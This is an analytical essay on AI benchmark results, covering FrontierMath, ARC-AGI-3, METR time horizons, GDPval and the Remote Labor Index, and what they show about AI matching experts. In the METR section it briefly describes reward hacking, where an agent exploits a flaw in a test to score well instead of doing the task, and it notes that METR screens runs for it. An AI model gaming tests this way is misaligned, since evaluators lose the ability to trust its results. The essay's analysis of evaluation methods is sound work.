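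AI now answers short, hard science questions better than people with PhDs in the subject. The blog From the New World objects to AI companies calling GPQA a test of reasoning. Its questions were chosen because clever people from other fields got them wrong, so the test mostly measures specialist knowledge, and a language model has read far more than any scientist. The objection seems right, but specialist knowledge is still a large part of being an expert. A bigger limitation is that GPQA is multiple choice, so it doesn't test whether an AI can do other parts of a chemist's job, such as deciding what to investigate, designing experiments and noticing when a reading looks wrong.

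### How long the hard benchmarks lasted

GPQA scores distinguished the best models from one another for more than two years. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) described the benchmark as clearly saturated, meaning the best systems did too well for their scores to distinguish them. Some later benchmarks were much harder at first but stayed useful for less time.

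FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, with the most difficult in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and that the hardest take several days. The model being tested can write and run Python programs and use up to a million tokens. It then submits a short program that returns its answer. A computer checks only the answer, so a correct guess based on an incomplete argument scores the same as a full proof.

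When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, a score of 97.6%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed another 7. If the models of July 2025 could solve the faulty problems as often as the sound ones, they would have scored about 8% instead of 5% with an accurate answer key. The corrections therefore explain little of the rise to 97.6%. The comparison with people is less exact because it relies on estimates of how long researchers would need. But the problems cover most major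 branches of modern mathematics, and it's hard to imagine one mathematician solving 40 of the 41.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns in a situation it has never met. The player enters a small puzzle environment and has to work out its rules and goal by acting. Two earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 compares AI with people in general, who can solve every environment. It therefore tests whether AI still lacks an ability that nearly everyone has, and matching people on it would not show expert skill.

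The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the test, reported a best score of 0.5% when it released the test in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that gives a model each task, manages its notes and carries out its moves. The lower score comes from a standard harness that treats all models alike, and the higher one from a harness with special features for OpenAI's model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. On average, Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers.

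The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals. The 99.9% score also counts when judging OpenAI's 2023 claim, because that claim was about AI systems, and a model with well-designed note-keeping is a system that people can use. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called this meaningful progress but said the foundation was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The foundation's puzzle worlds are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most workplaces.

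Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes it as an attempt at the final academic test with closed answers. No one person could provide an expert baseline, since nobody specializes in all of those subjects. A model with a very high score would know roughly what a whole university's specialists know between them, at least on questions with one known answer. Astra's success in mathematics did not fully carry over to this exam. It came last among the models in OpenAI's own table, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the launch figures.

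### Many benchmarks on one scale

Since the early models score near zero on the new tests and the new models score near 100% on the old ones, no single benchmark can track progress from GPT-4 to Astra. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it borrows a technique from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

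score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

A computer estimates these values by searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. This is possible because many models have taken several of the same tests. If model A gets 80% on an old test and 30% on a new one, the new test must be harder. If model B has taken only the new test and got 60%, it is probably more capable than A and would probably get more than 80% on the old test. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

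A point on this scale does not represent a fixed amount of skill. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Once a model is far above a benchmark's difficulty, gaining more points hardly changes its score on that benchmark.

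| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 to 144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153 to 157 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159 to 166 |

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The rate for models not trained to do this was 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024 and found rates of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Astra scored 167 in September 2026, close to the 165 expected from the recent trend.

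It is less clear that AI has begun improving faster at everything. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, an index built from WeirdML, and METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can finish. All but the WeirdML index showed strong evidence of faster progress, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. But those three measures draw mostly on mathematics and programming, whose easily checked answers suit reinforcement learning. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not been training their models for those conditions. It also has only a year of scores from before reasoning models, which may be too few to reveal a change.

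The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that this isn't true and made the assumption for simplicity. With 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, their formula predicted most results fairly well. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse on a test with images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths. They also suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet.

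The ECI's main drawback for judging the 2023 claim is that no point on it marks expert level. If the index kept rising by 14 points a year, it would be near 260 in May 2033, more than twice as far above Astra as Astra is above GPT-4. Even after a gain that large, nobody could tell from the score whether the model could run a hospital department.

### Mathematics

AI has begun to answer mathematical questions that experts tried and failed to answer. These answers are the best evidence so far for the skill part of the 2023 claim, because they hardly need an expert baseline.

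Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved math problems whose solutions a program can check. AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of them. Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, who had contributed the problem, confirmed the solution and planned to publish it. Three other models then solved the same problem.

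In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, a more famous result that followed on 20 May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years*. Mathematicians from several universities checked the proof, including Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Bloom had documented OpenAI's mistaken claim in October 2025 that AI had solved problems whose solutions were already in the literature, so he had reason to be sceptical.

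OpenAI's largest claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years nobody could show whether a smooth three-dimensional flow might break down, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which OpenAI published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof by an internal system that such a flow can break down. In the proof, a vortex in the fluid becomes thinner and faster until its speed grows without limit.

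International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began with nearly 100 AI agents, which spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations. OpenAI then set roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes. In 88 hours they exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports OpenAI's estimate that running the agents cost millions of dollars.

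The evidence that the proof is correct is strong but incomplete. GPT-6 Astra translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The check succeeded, so a mistake in the logic is very unlikely. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one the Clay Institute asked about, and to understand the 166-page paper. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News in September that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof "on the human side". The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

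The result is also narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the proof establishes statements C and D of the official problem, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Proving either one counts as a solution under the official wording, but whether a fluid can break down without such a force remains open.

Credit was also disputed. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a related problem about the Euler equations. OpenAI later acknowledged that they had solved that problem first. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations about where its own proof came from.

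In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that results without one could contain errors. A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that it is new or worth proving. The October 2025 mistake was about novelty, so the count of 722 is weak evidence until mathematicians have checked the papers.

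Even with these doubts, AI in 2026 appears to be better than most professional mathematicians at solving a precisely stated problem. But mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent the concepts needed to ask them, and there is much less evidence that AI can do either. In the Navier–Stokes project, people chose the problem and planned to approach it through easier ones. Success in mathematics, where answers are easily checked, is also a poor guide to performance in law or management.

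### Why scores can be too high or too low

A model's score is too high if it saw the questions or their answers during training, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI tried to measure the effect on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because it might have read about those flaws, OpenAI built another version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version, noze reports. Its knowledge ends in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so it could not have learned about the newer flaws in training. Those flaws may also have been harder to exploit, but the 61-point drop suggests that much of the perfect score came from memory.

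Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. This is a reason for some caution about Astra's 97.6% score, though the results on open problems make it much easier to believe.

Developers can also run a test repeatedly with slightly different prompts, harnesses or amounts of computing power, and publish the best result. Live Science reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, suspect OpenAI of this "benchmaxxing". Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch and 99.9% on the published page. After the launch, OpenAI changed its figure for Astra's rate of invented facts from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back.

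Broken questions usually push scores down. Errors affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and correcting them raised scores for all models but left their ranking broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Grading errors can also lower scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded a grader error on a problem that five versions of OpenAI's models had in fact solved. Formatting can lower scores too. Epoch AI found that some models scored below random guessing on GPQA because they were better at the subject than at following the required answer format.

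Scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified can be too low or too high. The benchmark gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software and runs automatic tests on its repairs. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. On those problems, about 82 in all or 16% of the benchmark, a good programmer could write a correct repair and still fail. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that would reject any other correct one. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* covers the audit, and Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

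Testers can fix a faulty question more easily than they can correct for a test's choice of subjects. According to Epoch AI, the old way to build a reasoning benchmark was to use text-only tasks that are easy to mark and that experts can do within several hours. Models still do poorly on tasks that don't fit this description. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the labelled parts of an IKEA flat-pack and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, the best model got about 40% right. People seem to manage the task in well under half an hour.

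Astra's results vary just as widely. The OpenAI scores listed by Live Science include 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 41.4% on AutomationBench, where an agent has to complete business tasks across several applications. The independent firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra was no better overall than its predecessor on a broad index of tests, and was worse at customer support and at reasoning over long documents.

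Tests could cover more kinds of work if people judged AI work as they already judge one another's. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Epoch AI suggests doing the same with law review articles and short-story contests. Test scores can show that AI exceeds experts in mathematics and on exam questions in science, but until there are many more results of this kind, they cover too few kinds of work to settle whether it does so in most fields.

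## The length of tasks AI systems can finish

A model can pass a hard exam and still be unable to complete a piece of work from start to finish. METR, whose data Ord used to estimate the cost of AI agents, tests this ability by measuring the length of the tasks agents can complete. Many forecasters rely on its results. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, though Witkin thinks it is almost useless for that purpose.

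*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. This is different from how long the agent can work by itself. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually spends much less than two hours on a two-hour task, because it writes code faster than a person and has to look up less.

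### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with a clear goal and a result that a computer can score. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger collection, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. When METR has no reliable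 times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

Next, METR gives the AI model a harness with the necessary tools and has it attempt each task six times. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. The chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t is

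P(t) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log<sub>2</sub> H − log<sub>2</sub> t)</sup>)

where H is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of H and β that best match the results. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

An agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 would have a 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1.2</sup>), or 77%, chance of finishing a half-hour task, which is two halvings shorter than the horizon. For an eight-hour task, which is two doublings longer, the chance falls to 23%. For an 80% chance, β(log<sub>2</sub> H − log<sub>2</sub> t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings shorter than the horizon, or about 24 minutes. This agent's 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of its 50% horizon.

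The curve gives an average over many tasks, and an agent's chance of finishing a particular task may be very different. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

### From minutes to a work week

In three years the horizon rose from a few minutes to more than a working day.

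| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
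| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | On METR's chart from May 2026 | At least 16 hours | No reliable upper limit |

The values up to Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March. The mistake was in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data is scarce. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

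The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that were too hard for it. Estimating a horizon requires some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A few tasks can change the result substantially. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that excluding the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, cut the Opus 4.6 horizon by 40%. The model had scored very well on some public machine-learning tasks, apparently without cheating.

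By May the problem had worsened, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore best read as a minimum. In June METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol conflicted with each other, and METR said they were not robust.

METR responded with a new set of tasks, some of which it estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week (roughly 40 hours), according to a report in The Information described in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The new tasks let METR test models on longer work, but estimates of how long people would need for such tasks are less reliable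 than measured times.

### How fast the horizon is growing

METR has published several doubling times for the length of tasks AI systems can finish, and they differ by a factor of more than two. Over two years, task length would grow 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time and 256-fold with a three-month one.

| Period | Task collection | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6x |
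| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6x |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10x |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17x |
| November 2026 update | New, longer tasks | About 3.6 months | 10x |

Part of the disagreement is about where the trend should start. Excluding earlier models shortens the doubling time, which suggests that progress has sped up, but it also leaves fewer models to estimate the trend from. The choice of tasks matters too. With the January task collection, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

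After the March correction, Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. The long-run figure of 196 days is well above that range, so the speed-up is probably real, at least on the kind of task METR tests. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how it surprised her. She had joined METR by January, when she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought that forecast was much too low.

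*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and expects that pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers could expand this training much faster than their total computing budgets while it took up a small part of them, but once it takes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The November estimate of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.

METR found that, on data up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted the trend much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, because it sees no sign of slowing. It adds that early data would fit S-shaped curves with many different ceilings almost equally well. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it also means that METR could not detect a ceiling from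 its data until growth had started to slow.

### Extrapolating to a year of work

A full-time work-year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings (2<sup>7</sup> = 128). That would take 28 months at one doubling every four months, which is close to the recent pace, or 49 months at the older pace of one every seven months.

An 80% horizon starts shorter than a 50% horizon and takes longer to reach the same length. In the table, it is assumed to be either a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the example above, or a tenth. The table starts from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart.

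| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 7.0 | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| 80%, if a fifth | 3.2 hours | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |
| 80%, if a tenth | 1.6 hours | 10.3 | 41 months (October 2029) | 72 months (May 2032) |

All six dates fall before May 2033, the deadline in the 2023 claim. The fastest published doubling time, 89 days, would move the 50% date up to January 2028. If we start instead from Astra's work week in September 2026, 5.6 doublings remain, which gives mid-2028 or the end of 2029. The November update therefore barely changes the answer.

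An error in the starting point changes the forecast date less than an error in the pace. If the true horizon is half of what METR measured, the date comes one doubling later, or four to seven months. But a slowdown lengthens every remaining doubling. Computing power will probably grow more slowly after about 2028. If the doubling time is four months until the end of 2028 and twelve months from then on, the June 2029 date in the table moves to mid-2030.

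Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has even steps, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may require more or less improvement than going from 1,000 hours to 2,000. An agent that can keep a project on course for a month may need little improvement to do so for a year, in which case the last doublings would come quickly. Or very long projects may need abilities that short tasks hardly test, such as noticing that the original plan was a mistake. Existing measurements don't show which is right, because nobody has tested agents on many tasks that long.

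A 2,000-hour task also differs from a year in a job. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't easily divide, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Translators and accountants spend most of the year on pieces of work that take hours or days, so AI could outperform them with a horizon far below a year if it did those pieces well enough. But a lawyer running an eighteen-month case has to keep track of it the whole time.

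### The human times

Witkin objects that METR's testers are few and unrepresentative, mostly people similar to METR's own staff. METR does have few human timings for the longest tasks. Its January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the others would take.

METR acknowledges that the times may be wrong and thinks they are probably too long for an experienced employee. The testers don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time, and an agent's horizon measured against that person would be shorter.

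Random errors in the task times also distort the horizons. If METR puts a task at 16 hours when it really takes four, an agent that completes it gets credit for a 16-hour task. Errors like this flatten the fitted curve, which tends to lower the 80% horizon and, for the best models, raise the 50% horizon. METR roughly estimates that correcting for them could reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

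In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR leaves out the attempts on which people failed. Counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%, because tasks that some skilled people fail are harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. But in every version of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

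Witkin is therefore right that the horizons are uncertain, but a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, which moves the dates in the table by five to eight months. ErnestScribbler suggests a bias that could change the doubling time, though only METR has the data to test for it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the real growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

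### The 50% bar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects to METR's use of a 50% success rate. After Mythos Preview reached 16 hours, his *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argued that the main problem with such systems is reliability, which a 50% bar doesn't address, and that an employee who failed half of all assignments would not last long. He added that METR's tasks would still be hard enough to separate the best models if METR required 80% or 95% success.

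Under the logistic formula with a β of 0.6, the 95% horizon is a thirtieth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a two-hundredth. A model with a 16-hour 50% horizon would be 95% reliable only on tasks of up to 32 minutes, and 99% reliable only up to about five minutes. Both figures come from parts of the curve well outside the range METR trusts. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

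METR argues that the 50% and 80% horizons, the lengths of tasks AI can complete at those success rates, have grown at similar rates, so horizons at higher success rates probably do too. If so, requiring a higher success rate delays when AI reaches a given task length but doesn't change the doubling time. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% adds 7.7 doublings. The 99% horizon would then reach one work-year in spring 2031 if it doubles every four months, or in late 2034, after the deadline, if it doubles every seven.

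But a 99% success rate is too strict a standard for matching experts. Skilled people also failed at some of METR's tasks, including some that nobody completed successfully. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks and count the failures of both.

An employer can also make up for some unreliability by running an agent again until the result passes a test, but this only helps with tasks the agent sometimes completes. In METR's results for GPT-5, a third of the tasks failed on every attempt, so repeated attempts would probably have solved little more than two-thirds. By comparison, if each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. Someone also has to know which attempt succeeded, which is hard when a program can't test the result and only an expert can judge it.

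Marcus also suspects that much of the recent progress came from tools built around the models, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from larger models. If he is right, the extrapolation may not hold, because gains from better tools need not keep pace with growth in computing power.

### From software to other fields

Marcus and METR both point out that the chart covers only software and closely related work. In a follow-up study of other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

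A field with a horizon 100 times shorter than software's is 6.6 doublings behind. If its horizon doubles at the same rate as software's, AI will reach any given task length there 27 months later than in software at four months per doubling, and 47 months later at seven. Counting from May 2026, the field's 50% horizon would pass a work-year in November 2030 at the faster rate and in April 2034 at the slower one. A field with a horizon 1,000 times shorter would be ten doublings behind and would pass a work-year in about January 2032 at the faster rate and April 2036 at the slower one.

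The skill part of the 2023 claim requires AI to exceed experts in *most* domains, so the dates for these slower fields matter more than the date for software. A slowdown would also affect those dates most. Software might pass a work-year before growth in computing power slows, but even on the faster trend, a field 100 times behind would still need almost six doublings at the end of 2028. If each doubling then took a year, the field would reach a work-year in late 2034.

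Even the assumption of equal growth is optimistic, because the faster progress that Epoch AI found was mostly in programming and mathematics. The slower doubling time may therefore be a better estimate for law or management, though it too is based mainly on software tasks.

### Realistic work and judgement

Witkin's most serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. He takes most of the evidence from Kwa and colleagues, who listed the differences themselves. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or sensible value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it seldom has to use a scarce resource carefully. Very few of the tasks are punishing. Lee adds that in real workplaces what needs doing may be unclear, the goal may change, and people may disagree about whether the work was good.

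METR agrees with much of this. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR assessed the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. A program can pass every test and still be too badly written to use. These are among the reasons METR gives for why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate jobs.

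Some evidence points the other way. In March Cotra pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, work that would take one person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a 12-hour horizon would suggest. Both projects had unusually exact specifications, however, so they show only what agents can do on very long tasks with clear goals.

Company records suggest a wide gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed only 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI does in practice.

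As far as the published accounts show, the November update was METR's first attempt to include judgement tasks alongside the longer software tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

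The models are improving at designing tests. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably a model can clear this bar without being useful to METR's staff, since otherwise the rating would contradict the verdict on the designs. Faisal judges the models more harshly and says none clears the bar on work that requires judgement.

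Two tasks are a small sample, and METR's researchers have a high standard because they specialize in designing such tests. But the 2023 claim is about exceeding experts, and the judges here were experts in the work. The result also fits how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, and it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

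Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Two verbal ratings a year apart show improvement but don't give a doubling time, so forecasters can't yet extrapolate a trend for this kind of work to 2033.

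## Trials on the work that professionals do

The most direct way to test the skill part of the 2023 claim is to give AI and a professional the same work and have someone competent compare the results. Few such trials exist because they are slow and expensive. The two broadest appeared in autumn 2025, and their results seemed to contradict each other. The best AI came close to matching experienced professionals in one but failed on 97.5% of projects in the other.

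### Office work in 44 occupations

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI chose 44 well-paid and mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. They hired people with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own jobs and to supply a finished piece of work for each task.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarizes some of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quotation that must meet World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

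The main comparison used 220 tasks, five from each occupation. Other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabeled work from the human and the AI, taking over an hour per comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better.

The best score had risen to 74% by February 2026, when Brand and Burnham reviewed the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro achieved it by winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%. It lost the other 26%, so graders preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's. The test has only 220 tasks, and a different selection could easily move the score by about six points either way.

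The results call for some caution because OpenAI designed the test and its own model leads it. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so graders may have guessed which work came from AI. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

A bigger problem for judging whether AI exceeds experts in *most* domains is that five tasks are too few to give a result for any one occupation. An average near 75% could mean that AI matches or beats professionals on three-quarters of the tasks in every occupation, or that it does so on every task in 33 occupations and on none in the other 11.

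### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI built a harder test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 completed projects, most from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each includes a brief, the files needed and the freelancer's finished work. One project was a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though half took under 12 hours.

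Three evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote. The AI's work passed only if it met the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and "a reasonable client" would accept it. Manus, the best of the first six agents, passed on six of 240 projects (2.5%). The evaluators found 46% of the AI work poor in quality and 36% incomplete, and about 18% had corrupt or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

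Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that American export controls had earlier interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, when the model's score was 16.1%, and that failing all the remaining projects would have lowered it to 14.6%.

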